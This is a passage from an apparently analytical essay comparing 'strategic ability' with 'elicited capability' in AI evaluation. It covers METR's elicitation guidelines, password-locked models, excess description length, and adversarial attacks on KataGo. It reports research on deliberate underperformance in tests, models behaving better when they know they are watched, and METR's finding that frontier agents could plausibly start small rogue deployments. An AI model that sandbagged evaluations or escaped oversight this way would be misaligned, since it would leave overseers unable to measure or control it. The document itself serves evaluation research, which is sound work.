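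| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

In the standard harness, the score depends heavily on how much computation the model may use, although a little reasoning was worse than none. With OpenAI's memory features, the amount of computation hardly affects the score. An evaluator who had tested only the standard harness might have concluded that the model needed more thinking time, when better memory would have helped far more. The standard run also cost less with maximum reasoning than with none, at about $26,000 compared with about $50,000.

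In November 2026, the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 100 per cent (ARC Prize, *Results*), but only in the adapted setup (Faisal 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

ARC Prize used a standard harness to compare all models under the same minimal conditions. Its co-founder François Chollet has since accepted some adaptation. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes him as ruling out harnesses built for the benchmark but allowing general settings "that are available to all API users". That rule is sensible for a competition, but an attacker can build a harness for a particular target, so an evaluation of what attackers could do with a model has to allow for such harnesses too.

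The setup mattered much more here than in METR's comparison, probably because the scaffolds METR compared all worked reasonably well. ARC Prize's standard harness discarded the models' earlier reasoning, which OpenAI's models depend on because they are trained with it still in view. If that is right, fixing a bad setup can raise a score a lot, but once the setup works, further improvements may add little.

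### Deciding which failures to fix

Evaluators have to work out whether a failure is due to the setup or to the model. METR published guidelines for this in 2024. They are meant to help evaluators measure what people could probably get from the model with moderate extra work, without the evaluators having to do all of that work themselves.

The evaluators divide their tasks into a *development set*, which they can use to improve the system, and a *test set*, which they save for the final measurement. Otherwise they might end up with a scaffold that works well on the tasks they had in front of them and nowhere else. They start with a model that has had at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions and using tools, and they give it the best scaffold available. Then they run the development tasks, read the failed runs and sort the failures into three groups:

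- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. A bug may cut off the instructions, the model may refuse, or the agent may submit an answer without checking it even though most of its budget is left.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix. For example, the model may reason wrongly about a difficult technical concept.
- *Tradeoffs* have an easy fix for the task at hand, but the fix may cause problems on other tasks. An agent that checks every step may run out of budget, while one that checks less may miss its mistakes.

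The improved prompt in the two-door game was a tradeoff, since it got the model past one guard but made it lose to another.

It can be hard to tell whether a failure is spurious. METR suggests asking whether an attentive person with no special expertise could spot and correct it, and whether the model keeps making the same mistake in the same direction. If a model always underestimates how difficult tasks are, a little training would probably fix the problem, but if it sometimes underestimates and sometimes overestimates, the problem is with its judgement.

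The rest of the procedure goes like this:

1. On the development set, fix every spurious failure. Make an honest effort to reduce the real ones through training or better scaffolding, and do the same for tradeoffs or decide to treat them as spurious.
2. Repeat until no spurious failures remain and all the major kinds of failure have had attention. It is also acceptable to stop after dealing with the five most important kinds if new ones keep appearing.
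3. Run the test set. If a spurious failure turns up, fix it and run the task again, correct the mistake and let the agent continue from there, or count the run as a success.
4. Leave the other failures as they are, and write down why the model failed in each case.

The choice in step 3 can make a large difference. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 tasks and succeeds at 10 of the 50 it attempts. Its success rate is 10 per cent if refusals count as failures, 60 per cent if they count as successes, and 20 per cent if they are left out, as Harding and Sharadin's test for trying implies they should be. Counting refusals as successes is cautious but may greatly overstate what the model can do. If evaluators have the necessary access, stopping the model from refusing and running the tasks again gives a better answer than any of these conventions.

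So much discretion invites abuse, especially if a developer evaluates its own model and would prefer a low score. METR wants a third party to be able to check the reasons for each failure against the records of the runs. If the score falls after the evaluators exclude or repeat some runs, METR regards that as evidence of gaming. Other warning signs are failures on easy tasks, a much higher score on the development set than on the test set, and very uneven results. An agent that scores 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 out of 10 on the same task may be crashing, guessing or reading ambiguous instructions in different ways.

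Successes can also be spurious, for instance when the scoring program accepts a wrong answer or the model has memorised the solution. METR is stricter about rerunning tasks in these cases. It says evaluators should change and rerun a task only if there is a clear bug, or if people who try it again find it significantly easier than before. A high score alone does not justify excluding a task as memorised.

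Finally, the evaluators have to say that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that they don't think another team would be likely to do significantly better. METR does not expect certainty. If another team tried 100 strategies, one might well produce a large improvement within a week, but the evaluators only need to vouch that no known approach would predictably do so.

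The best check on elicitation is to let another team try it. OpenAI was in effect that other team for ARC-AGI-3, when it tripled the score by using two settings that were already standard in its own products. Someone who knew about those settings could not have made METR's declaration about the original result.

METR called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses" and had not yet run a full evaluation this way when it published them. Under the guidelines, evaluators should also confirm that they have left a large enough safety margin for later improvements. The margin has to cover the *elicitation gap*, the difference between the performance they obtained and the best that a stated amount of further effort would obtain. METR's work on GPT-4 agents was an early attempt to estimate the size of that gap.

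### Whose effort counts

How much further elicitation effort evaluators should allow for depends on who might make that effort. A teenager with a chat window and an intelligence service with stolen weights will get different results from the same model. The AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* distinguishes malicious actors by their technical skill at elicitation, their expertise in the subject, and the computing power they can afford.

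An attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge and money each affect different elicitation methods. Someone with no technical skill can type prompts but may be unable to build a scaffold. Someone who knows little biology may ask the wrong questions about a pathogen and fail to notice a wrong answer. Someone with little money cannot run many copies of a model at once or try a task hundreds of times. Evaluators who specify an attacker therefore also specify a budget, which the definition of elicited capability requires.

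The protocol is a checklist for the institute's own researchers. They have to establish a baseline, run a small pilot study first and keep test data out of training. They also have to look for glaring failures, make sure the model has suitable tools and try every prompting technique that might help. They report both the techniques that worked and those that did not, so that colleagues do not repeat the effort.

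The AI Security Institute calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and says that what works for one model or task often doesn't work for another. It cites research in which elicitation improved performance by as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have. This is hard to reconcile with the small improvement METR got with GPT-4 agents, unless the gain depends strongly on the task and on how good the starting point is, as the results on ARC-AGI-3 suggest.

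### Skills behind a password

Evaluators cannot tell from a checklist how much they have missed, because nobody knows a real model's full capability in advance. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by creating models whose hidden capabilities they knew.

The researchers trained a fairly capable model to imitate good answers when the prompt contained a password, and a much weaker model's answers when it did not. The resulting *password-locked model* looks weak to anyone without the password. They then tried to recover the hidden performance by fine-tuning the model without using the password. To measure how much they had recovered, they compared the fine-tuned model's performance with the locked model's performance when given the password.

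Most of the locked models had about 7 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024. The four main tasks were writing code, solving mathematics problems, explaining what was wrong with a piece of code, and answering multiple-choice questions.

Supervised fine-tuning worked very well. On tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance, while multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred. Demonstrations in one locked subject usually unlocked the others too, even when each had its own password, but demonstrations from a subject that had never been locked were not very effective.

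The quality of the demonstrations mattered more than their number. With demonstrations from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often fell far below what it could do with the password. More of these demonstrations did not close the gap. This is a problem for testing models that may be better at a task than the people available to demonstrate it.

Reinforcement learning does not need demonstrations, but it was less reliable. In one version, the model produced 640 solutions in each of 50 rounds and trained on the best 64 from each round. This recovered most of the hidden skill at writing code and at finding mistakes in it. It worked much less well in mathematics, because the locked model had learned to imitate a weak model that hardly ever solved a problem. If only one solution in 10,000 is correct, a round of 640 has about a 94 per cent chance of containing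 no correct solution, which leaves the model nothing useful to learn from.

Greenblatt and colleagues also trained some very small models that were locked from the beginning, to test whether these skills had been easy to recover because the lock was only a superficial change to a finished model. Unlocking the small models took two to four times as much data, which was still not much.

The paper acknowledges limits to its findings. The locked models hid a skill according to a simple rule, whereas a real model might hide one for more complicated reasons. They had also been specially trained in the hidden skill, which may have made it easier to recover. And because they imitated a weak model that was trying to answer correctly, they sometimes did. Reinforcement learning could reward those right answers, so it might work less well on a real model that avoids them altogether.

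That last possibility has become more pressing since 2024. METR reports that AI systems typically know when they are being tested and behave better in tests, and it warns that capable models may also adjust their performance in tests of capability. It has improved the automated monitors it uses to look for cheating and deliberate underperformance. Fine-tuning affects a password-locked model only through the training itself, whereas a model that recognises an evaluation might choose its answers with the evaluation in mind.

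### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning a password-locked model clearly reveals a skill, because the researchers know the skill was there. An ordinary model that fails before fine-tuning and succeeds afterwards is harder to interpret, because the training may have revealed a skill the model already had or taught it a new one. Both cases can produce the same scores before and after training.

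Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) point out in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that people with few resources may be able to unlock a skill a model already has. Teaching it a new skill takes more information, and the amount needed is easier to predict.

When a small amount of fine-tuning was enough to elicit a skill, Harding and Sharadin took this as indirect evidence that the model already had it. The number of examples is a rough measure of the amount of fine-tuning, but it can mislead. Greenblatt and colleagues needed hundreds of multiple-choice questions to elicit a skill they knew the model had. They suggest this was because each answer provided so little information. The correct choice among four options provides at most two bits, while a page of working code provides far more. A single example could also be long enough to teach something new. A prompt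 that contains an entire French–English dictionary counts as one example, but it would be odd to say that the model already knew the words in it.

Donoway and colleagues therefore measure bits of information instead of examples. Their measure, *excess description length* (EDL), is based on how surprising the correct answers are to the model during training. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of p, the answer costs −log₂ p bits. An answer with a probability of 1/16 costs 4 bits, and one with a probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit. For n training examples,

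EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on the i-th answer just before the model trains on it, and L is the average loss on answers to new questions after training. The sum measures how poorly the model predicted the answers during training. Subtracting n × L removes the loss that remains after training, which leaves what the model has learned about the task in general.

In an invented case, two models both start at 4 bits per answer and end at 1 bit after 100 examples. The first needs only one example to do the task well, so its answers take 4 bits, then 1 bit each, for a total of 103. Its EDL is 103 − 100, or 3 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 2.5 bits per answer, for a total of 250 and an EDL of 150 bits. Comparing scores before and after training would not distinguish the two models, but the second has taken in 50 times as much information.

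One example can be enough when a model already has the capability but the question doesn't specify what kind of answer the evaluator wants. Donoway and colleagues mention the question "What is 2 + 2?", to which a model that can add might reply "4", "A simple addition problem" or "2 × 2". A single example shows which kind of answer is wanted. Learning a subject with many separate parts takes more examples, because they have to cover every part. If a task has ten concepts and each example shows one at random, it takes about 29 examples on average to cover them all.

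Evaluators can look at how the EDL per example changes as the amount of training data grows. If training reveals a skill the model already has, the EDL per example should fall, because the first few examples bring out most of the skill. If training teaches a new skill, it may rise at first, because later examples help the model make sense of earlier ones.

Experiments support the difference in scale. *Bits That Count* (2026) applied EDL to several families of models and to tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It found that revealing a skill takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching one to a comparable level, and that a few bits from one example can sometimes unlock much of a model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) limited how many parameters training could change. Adjusting 10 to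 100 randomly chosen parameters closed up to half of the performance gap between the original model and a fully fine-tuned one. Adjusting thousands to tens of thousands closed 95 per cent of the gap, though this was still a tiny fraction of each model's parameters.

The most direct evidence that EDL tracks what a model already knows comes from an experiment that changed what models knew. Donoway and colleagues report that they first taught models a skill, such as multiplication, in one form and then fine-tuned them on a related task. Without the first step, the fine-tuning had looked like teaching a skill, but now it looked like revealing one and required roughly 10 to 100 times less information.

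EDL has weaknesses as a test. Some of what a model learns early in training may be only the required format, such as beginning with "The answer is", and this can be mistaken for the elicitation of an existing skill, so Donoway and colleagues recommend scoring only the answer itself. EDL also depends on the training method, so values from different methods are not comparable. A low EDL does not show that the model understands anything, because EDL measures improvement in the model's predictions, however the model achieves it.

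For a claim of elicited capability, the stated budget matters more than whether training revealed the skill or taught it. A skill the model learned entirely from 10,000 expert demonstrations counts if the budget includes them. If the budget covers only prompts, a skill that one training example would unlock does not count, even though someone who stole the weights could unlock it within minutes. Evaluators who know that a skill takes only a few more bits of information to elicit can at least warn that a slightly larger budget would change their conclusion.

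So far, the theory behind EDL covers only supervised fine-tuning. It does not extend to reinforcement learning, where a model learns from its own attempts and there are no correct answers whose description lengths can be added up in the same way.

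## Where the two readings give different verdicts

Logicians who study strategies and evaluators who test AI models work in separate literatures, and neither group seems to have compared its meaning of "can" with the other's. This section therefore compares the two readings from their definitions, using mostly elementary logic and probability.

### One notation for both

Let X be the outcome in question, such as getting into a network. Let v stand for one complete rule for how everything outside the agent behaves, such as one guard's schedule of locked doors. The two readings then look like this:

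- *Strategic ability*: ∃s ∈ S ∀v ∈ V (s achieves X in v)
- *Elicited capability*: ∃e ∈ E (the model under e achieves X with probability at least t, for v drawn from D)

S is a set of strategies and V is a set of environments. E contains every elicitation within the budget B, and D is the distribution of environments in which evaluators test the model. If the outcome depends partly on chance, the strategic formula also needs a minimum probability p, so that s must achieve X with probability at least p in each v.

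Neither claim is definite until someone specifies which strategies or elicitations count, which environments count and how much success is enough. The choice of environments often matters most. Suppose a model always fails in one environment out of a thousand and always succeeds in the rest. If D weights them equally, the model's success rate is 99.9 per cent, but its behaviour does not guarantee success in all thousand. Requiring success in every environment is the same as requiring it under every distribution over V, including the one that puts all its weight on the worst case.

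*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, 2026) argues that a claim of general intelligence is undefined unless it specifies a family of tasks, a distribution over them, a measure of performance and a budget. The same seems true of claims about narrower capabilities. The paper also proves that an arbitrarily small change in the distribution can make a claim of general intelligence false.

How worrying a small change in the distribution of environments is depends on what "small" means. If two distributions never differ by more than 1 percentage point in the probability they give to any set of environments, the model's success rates under them differ by at most 1 point, so the verdict can change only if the model is within 1 point of the threshold. If "small" instead means that each new environment closely resembles an old one, the success rate can fall sharply.

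Harding and Sharadin recommend tests with *ecological validity*, meaning test conditions that resemble those in which people will use the model. This is good advice unless someone is choosing the conditions to make the model fail.

### The strategies open to a trained network

A chess player can choose between plans, but it is much less clear what a trained network can choose between. Once the weights, prompt and scaffold are fixed, a language model carries out one *policy*, which gives the probability of each possible output after each possible history of inputs. The model may write out two plans and then follow the second, but that is part of the same policy. Random sampling makes the policy randomised but doesn't add another one.

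There are at least three sets of strategies that S could contain:

- every mathematical function from histories to moves;
- every policy that someone could bring the model to carry out within the budget B;
- the one policy that the model carries out now.

With the first set, as in ordinary ATL, the verdict depends on the available moves and not on the model. The last set has only one candidate, so "there is a strategy" adds nothing. Alur and colleagues distinguish the choices a system makes from the choices its environment makes. A fixed network has no choices of its own left to make, so the claim reduces to the ATL formula with an empty pair of brackets, which means that X comes about whatever happens.

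That is useful to know about a program, but it is a strange account of ability. On that account, a model that refuses every request to attack a network is unable to attack one, even if adding one sentence to the prompt would change its behaviour.

The middle set seems closest to what people want to know about a model, although its size depends heavily on how much elicitation is allowed. It could be small if evaluators may only change the prompt, but if they may train the model for as long as they like, it could include almost any policy the architecture can represent. The verdict would then reflect the training more than the original model.

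Each set contains the next one on the list, assuming that leaving the model alone fits within the budget. So moving to a larger set can turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse.

### Hex: a winning strategy that nobody can play

The board game Hex shows how much the first set can differ from the other two. Two players take turns placing stones on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, usually 11 by 11, and the stones never move. One player tries to connect the top edge to the bottom, and the other tries to connect the left edge to the right. Exactly one of them will succeed.

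In a finite game with no draws, no chance and no hidden information, one of the players must have a winning strategy. A short argument proves that in Hex it is the player who moves first:

1. Suppose the second player had a winning strategy.
2. The first player could then place a stone anywhere, ignore it, and follow that strategy herself on a mirrored board.
3. If the strategy ever told her to play where her extra stone already lay, she could place another stone anywhere.
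4. An extra stone never hurts in Hex, so she would win. But the second player would also win, which is impossible.

This proof doesn't show where the first player should put even one stone. The backwards procedure for ATL would find a strategy in principle, but there are up to 3¹²¹, or about 5 × 10⁵⁷, arrangements of the board, since each of the 121 cells may be empty or hold a stone of either colour. Nobody can write down a winning strategy for large boards.

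On the strategic reading with all functions allowed, any player who moves first can win at Hex against any opponent. That holds even if the first player is UNIFORM, Harding and Sharadin's imaginary model that picks its outputs at random. On the elicited reading, UNIFORM can't win at Hex, because no prompt affects how it picks its outputs. So strategic ability does not entail elicited capability.

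Conversely, elicited capability doesn't entail strategic ability. The second player in Hex has no winning strategy, since the first player has one. But *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues) counts Hex among the games in which self-trained programs have surpassed people. If such a program moves second and wins nearly all its games against human players, then on the elicited reading it can beat them, even though no strategy guarantees it a win.

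We may not be able to tell from match results alone which kind of ability a program has. On a 19-by-19 Hex board, the best network that Ju and colleagues trained won 58 per cent of 1,000 games against MoHex, which has won several championships. If the two took turns to move first, the network could have been somewhat better than MoHex in both roles, or it could have played perfectly when it moved first and won about one game in six when it moved second.

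Even a winning strategy that people can state may be hard for a program to learn. In the game of Nim, players remove objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last one wins. A short arithmetical rule wins from every position where a win is possible. Nim is an *impartial* game, meaning both players always have the same moves available. *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games* (2026) cites an argument by Zhou and Riis that programs trained by playing against themselves may become "champions" at such games, able to beat the opponents they meet, without becoming "experts", who play perfectly.

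### Go: superhuman programs with a weakness

Go provides the best evidence of how a champion can fail. Players place stones to surround territory, and they capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them completely. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program, learned by playing against itself and is far better than any human professional. It searches ahead before each move, and researchers measure this search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions it examines.

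There was some reason to expect such a program to be hard to exploit, because in theory an idealised form of self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether this held in practice by training other programs solely to beat KataGo.

Researchers froze one version of KataGo and had an adversary play it repeatedly, learning only from its own moves. When searching ahead, the adversary ran KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, whereas an ordinary Go program assumes its opponent will play as it would. The adversary started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it improved.

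The first adversary tricked KataGo into ending the game too early. It won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search, and was trained with 0.13 per cent of the computation used to train KataGo. Wang and colleagues then gave KataGo a fixed rule against this mistake and trained a second adversary, which exploited a different weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing all of it.

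This *cyclic attack* won more than 97 per cent of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and still won 72 per cent when KataGo used 10 million visits per move. But even amateurs could beat the adversary. Human experts learned the attack and used it without a computer.

In the notation above, each adversary is a single environment v, and one is enough to refute a claim about every v. Regardless of KataGo's record against professionals, its policy at superhuman settings guaranteed a win rate of at most about 3 per cent, and at most 28 per cent with 10 million visits. A successful attack sets an upper bound on what a policy guarantees, much as a successful elicitation sets a lower bound on what a model can do.

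The attack does not show that KataGo lacks strategic ability in the sense that allows every function as a strategy. Under rules that forbid repeated positions and exclude draws, one colour has a winning strategy in Go, just as in Hex. Both KataGo and a beginner could make the moves of that strategy.

### Attempts to repair the weakness

If KataGo's policy fails, more training might still produce a policy that doesn't. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences that each change how a network learns.

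KataGo's developer had begun the first defence in December 2022 by starting a small share of the training games from positions with rings. The resulting networks defended well against the original adversary. Tseng and colleagues then trained new adversaries. One used a completely different tactic, getting KataGo to give up two stones for no gain, and won 91 per cent of games against the network from December 2023 at 512 visits. Another used a larger ring and won 56 per cent against the network from May 2024, even at 65,536 visits.

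The second defence was an arms race. Over nine rounds, the researchers trained KataGo against the latest adversary and then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo network could beat the adversaries from all the earlier rounds. But the final adversary, with about a quarter as much training, still won 42 per cent of games against that network at 65,536 visits.

A separately trained adversary won 81 per cent of games against the same network at 512 visits. The adversary's win rate fell to 4 per cent at 4,096 visits, according to *Iterated adversarial training*, a page on the project's website. More search was a good defence against this attack but a much weaker one against the other.

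For the third defence, the team replaced KataGo's usual network, which processes the board in small neighbourhoods, with a *vision transformer*, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. Their program reached professional strength but lost to the same attack. The project's page *Vision transformer* reports that five other leading Go programs have the same weakness. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because training a program only against itself does little to make it explore strange positions.

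Ju and colleagues had better results in 2025 with a network that combines both types of layer. In a test based on 24 games by the original adversary, the attack's success rate fell from 70 to 24 per cent. But KataGo's retrained networks had also done well against old adversaries before new ones beat them, so this result is weak evidence of how the network would do against an adversary trained to beat it.

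In Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, KataGo's developer says the program now evaluates the vast majority of these positions correctly, but he still considers the underlying problem unsolved. The usual rule of thumb for whether a group of stones is safe fails when the group forms a ring. People learn this exception from a few examples, but the network seems to need examples of every variation, and there are too many to cover.

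凤凰网's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) quotes the former world champion Ke Jie as saying in an August 2026 livestream that someone who plays chaotic, deliberately foolish moves can now beat the best programs, even after giving them a nine-stone head start. He gave no win rates, but his account fits what Wu says about the remaining gaps.

The experiments show that a Go network can be far better than any human against ordinary opponents even when three serious attempts to make it withstand every attack have failed. Other training methods might still succeed.

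### A mixed reading

The Go experiments suggest a third claim, which takes its first half from elicited capability and its second half from strategic ability:

∃e ∈ E ∀v ∈ V (the model under e achieves X in v with probability at least t)

On the *mixed reading*, someone can, within the budget, get the model to carry out a single policy that succeeds often enough in every environment. This reading entails both of the others under fairly mild assumptions.

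Strategic ability entails elicited capability if the budget and the threshold t are the same for both and every environment in the tested distribution D belongs to V. If the success rate is at least t in each environment in V, its average over D is also at least t.

It also entails strategic ability with probability t, as long as S includes the policy in question. This condition usually holds even if S contains only uniform strategies, because a model can react only to what is in its input. The entailment fails if the input includes things the agent in the formal game is not supposed to see, such as the defenders' plans. Strategic ability with certainty follows only if none of the policy's possible outcomes is a failure, including outcomes with probability zero.

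A system can have both of the other abilities and still lack the mixed one. In the game where the lock stays on one door and the agent gets two tries, the strategy "left, then right" always wins. Suppose a model picks left both times whatever anyone does to it within the budget, and evaluators test it only with the right door locked. A winning strategy exists and the model passes every test, but it has no policy that would get it through if the left door were locked.

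Suppose evaluators could show the much stronger result that for every distribution D over V, some elicitation has a success rate of at least t. There may still be no single elicitation that works in every environment. But if there are finitely many elicitations and environments, von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some random mixture of the elicitations succeeds with probability at least t in every environment. This requires that the environment cannot depend on which elicitation was drawn.

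In the original two-door game with three rounds, for example, each of the eight fixed lists of doors loses to one guard. Each guard loses to seven of the eight lists, so for any distribution of guards, at least one list wins with probability 7/8 or more. By the theorem, a random mixture of lists wins with probability 7/8 against every guard, and tossing a coin in each round is such a mixture.

The table compares the readings in four cases, with 80 per cent as the required success rate.

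| Case | Some strategy, every environment | Some reachable policy, every environment | Some elicitation, tested environments |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNIFORM, moving first in Hex | Yes | No | No |
| A superhuman program, moving second in Hex, tested on people | No | No | Yes |
| KataGo, playing the colour that perfect play favours, tested on professionals who play normally | Yes | Unknown, none found so far | Yes |
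| A coin-tossing model in the three-round two-door game | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Nobody can check every environment in complicated settings. Wang and colleagues note that it is infeasible to calculate exactly how exploitable a policy is in Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions. Tseng and colleagues therefore use more modest standards. One is that training a successful adversary should take a lot of computation, and another is that the program should not make losing blunders that a person would avoid.

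The first of these standards puts a budget on the environment, just as elicited capability puts one on the evaluator. "Every environment" becomes "every environment that an opponent with this budget could produce". Such a claim is still hard to prove, but failed attacks provide some evidence for it, and one successful attack within the budget refutes it.

### Which reading fits the word "can"?

A golfer who sinks nine out of ten short putts can sink short putts. No stroke of hers is sure to work, because her hands shake slightly and the green is slightly uneven. If "can" required a guarantee, hardly any human skill would count as an ability. This is a good reason to think that people don't normally mean "can" in the strategic sense, at least in the version that requires certain success.

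One could defend that reading by saying that it holds the golfer's surroundings fixed. Santorio proposes something like this for darts in *Ability Modals as Causal Modals*. In ordinary conditions, with no sudden gust of wind and nobody pushing her, an expert's intention to throw is enough to bring about a hit, whereas a poor player also needs luck.

But real experts also miss in ordinary conditions. Someone could count each tremor of the hand as an unfavourable condition and exclude those throws, but the same excuse would then cover the poor player, who also hits the target whenever nothing goes wrong. Comparing their success rates is a much simpler way to tell the two players apart.

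The strategic reading can also include a success rate. If the golfer sinks at least 80 per cent of her putts on every green in V, she has a strategy that guarantees a success probability of at least 0.8. I think this answers the objection about certainty, but her guarantee still depends on the green where she putts worst. If she sinks only half her putts on one green in V, the guarantee drops to 0.5, however rarely she plays there.

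A second reply is that the golfer has a *general* ability, while the strategic reading concerns a particular occasion. Santorio distinguishes being able to hit the bull's-eye on the next throw from being able to hit it when playing darts. Harding and Sharadin say that their analysis covers only general capabilities, whereas an ATL formula is true or false at a particular state of a game. The distinction is real, but even ability on a particular occasion doesn't require guaranteed success. A good golfer standing over an easy putt can sink it even though she might miss.

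Jaster's "success view" (*Agents' Abilities*, 2020) defines having an ability as succeeding in a large enough proportion of the relevant possible situations. On this view, abilities come in degrees and depend on which situations are relevant. Jaster points out that some people can do a handstand, but very few can do one while drunk.

Her view has nearly the same form as elicited capability, with the relevant situations in place of the tested ones. It also faces the same difficulty if there are infinitely many situations, because "a large enough proportion" then has no obvious meaning until someone decides how to weight them, which amounts to choosing D.

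Weak versions of the elicited reading have the opposite problem, because they count luck as ability. Kenny's hopeless darts player might hit the bull's-eye on his next throw, but that doesn't make him able to hit it. Santorio notes that people may say a beginner "can" hit the bull's-eye on this throw because beginners are sometimes lucky, but that it sounds wrong to say for that reason that she "is able to". An evaluator who reports that a model "can" do something after one success in many attempts may be using the weaker sense while readers assume the stronger one.

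A short run of successes is also weak evidence of reliable ability. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked Go player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo 2–1 with a two-stone advantage. He told reporters that he still couldn't say with confidence that he could beat it consistently on those terms (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). His caution was reasonable, because a player with only a 30 per cent chance of winning each game would win at least two out of three about 22 per cent of the time.

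Searching for a good elicitation makes luck a bigger problem. Suppose evaluators try 100 prompts, run each one ten times and report the best result. If the model's true success rate is 10 per cent under every prompt, there is about a 72 per cent chance that at least one prompt will succeed four or more times, and the evaluators would then report a rate of 40 per cent or higher. They can correct for this by running the winning prompt again and reporting only the new results.

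With that precaution and a stated threshold, the elicited reading fits most everyday uses of "can" better than the strategic one. English speakers usually use an explicit word, such as "anyone", when they want to claim more. "KataGo can beat professionals" is true, but it becomes false if "anyone" replaces "professionals".

One exception is Santorio's sentence "Steel is able to withstand a pressure of 100 tons." An engineer who reads this will expect the steel to hold every time it is under that pressure, and would not accept nine successful tests out of ten.

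## What follows when a test finds no ability

When a model fails a dangerous-capability evaluation, the evaluators may report that it "cannot" do X, and others may then treat X as ruled out. How much this finding rules out depends on which reading of "can" applies.

### Two ways of saying "cannot"

Negating the two formulas gives:

- *No strategic ability*: ∀s ∈ S ∃v ∈ V (s fails to achieve X in v)
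- *No elicited capability*: ∀e ∈ E (the model under e achieves X with probability below t, for v drawn from D)

A lack of strategic ability means that every strategy fails in at least one environment, which may rarely occur. A burglar may be able to get into any house in town and still have no method that opens every lock, because none of them opens the bank vault. Similarly, the agent in the three-round two-door game has no strategy that guarantees it gets through, but if it picks doors by tossing a coin, its chance of getting through is at least seven in eight, whatever the guard does.

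The second negation is more reassuring because it covers everything evaluators could do with the model within the budget. But its meaning depends heavily on the success threshold t. If t is 80 per cent, a model that succeeds 79 per cent of the time counts as lacking the capability. A high threshold makes sense for someone who wants to rely on the model to do X, but someone who wants to rule X out needs a very low one, especially if attackers can retry.

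The negative claim is also hard to establish because it covers every elicitation in E, while evaluators observe only that the model failed under the elicitations they tried.

### When one side can force its result

When a model checker finds that an attacker has no strategy that guarantees a breach, the defenders may still be unable to prevent one. Alur and colleagues explain why by distinguishing two abilities. A group can *enforce* an outcome if it has strategies that bring it about whatever the others do, and can *avoid* it if it has strategies that prevent it whatever the others do. If the attacker can enforce a breach, the defenders cannot avoid one. The converse does not hold, so the attacker may be unable to enforce a breach that the defenders are also unable to avoid.

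In their example, two players each choose move 1 or move 2 at the same time, and p becomes true if the moves match. Player 1 cannot enforce p, because player 2 may choose the other move. Player 2 cannot avoid p either, because he may choose the same move as player 1. A single round of the two-door game has this structure.

Things are different in finite games where the players take turns and see everything. There, one side can always force its result, a property called *determinacy*. The backwards procedure for ATL shows why. For "eventually X", it collects the states from which the attacker can force X. Now take any state that it leaves out:

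1. If it is the attacker's turn, all his moves lead to other states outside the set. Otherwise the procedure would have added this state.
2. If it is the defender's turn, at least one of her moves leads to a state outside the set, and she can choose it.
3. A defender who always does so keeps the game outside the set for ever, so X never happens.

When both sides move at once, the second step fails. The defender still has a good answer to each of the attacker's moves, but different moves may need different answers, and she has to choose before she sees his move.

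The railway crossing is a turn-based game in which the controller can keep the train out for ever. But when information is hidden, it can happen that neither side can guarantee the result it wants, even if the players take turns. For example, if the guard locks a door out of sight and the agent then gets one try, the agent cannot be sure of getting through, and the guard cannot be sure of stopping it.

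| Version of the two-door game | Can the agent guarantee that it gets through? | Can the guard guarantee that it doesn't? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent sees the locked door, then picks | Yes | No |
| Guard sees the agent's pick, then locks | No | Yes |
| Both move at once | No | No |
| Guard locks first, out of sight, and the agent has one try | No | No |

Letting both sides randomise restores some of the symmetry. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, a finite game between two such sides has a *value*, which is the highest probability of success that the attacker can guarantee and also the lowest to which the defender can limit him. The value of the three-round two-door game is 7/8. If someone proves that the attacker in a finite game like this cannot guarantee more than a 1 per cent chance of success, then the defender has a strategy that limits him to 1 per cent. The defender may not know that strategy,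 just as nobody knows a winning strategy for Hex on a large board.

### What a claim of safety has to say

In a real network, attackers and defenders act at the same time and neither sees everything the other does. Showing that the attacker has no guaranteed way in therefore tells the defenders very little. A claim of safety needs positive content, and there are two obvious forms it could take:

- The defenders have a strategy that ensures X never happens, and they will use it. In ATL, the first half is ⟨⟨defenders⟩⟩ always not X.
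- The probability of X stays below a stated limit, for stated attackers over a stated period.

A conclusion from METR's first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in 2026, comes close to the first form. METR studied whether the most capable AI agents inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could start a *rogue deployment*, a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal one, but that they could not hide a large one from an active investigation by the company or make one that would survive a high-priority effort to shut it down.

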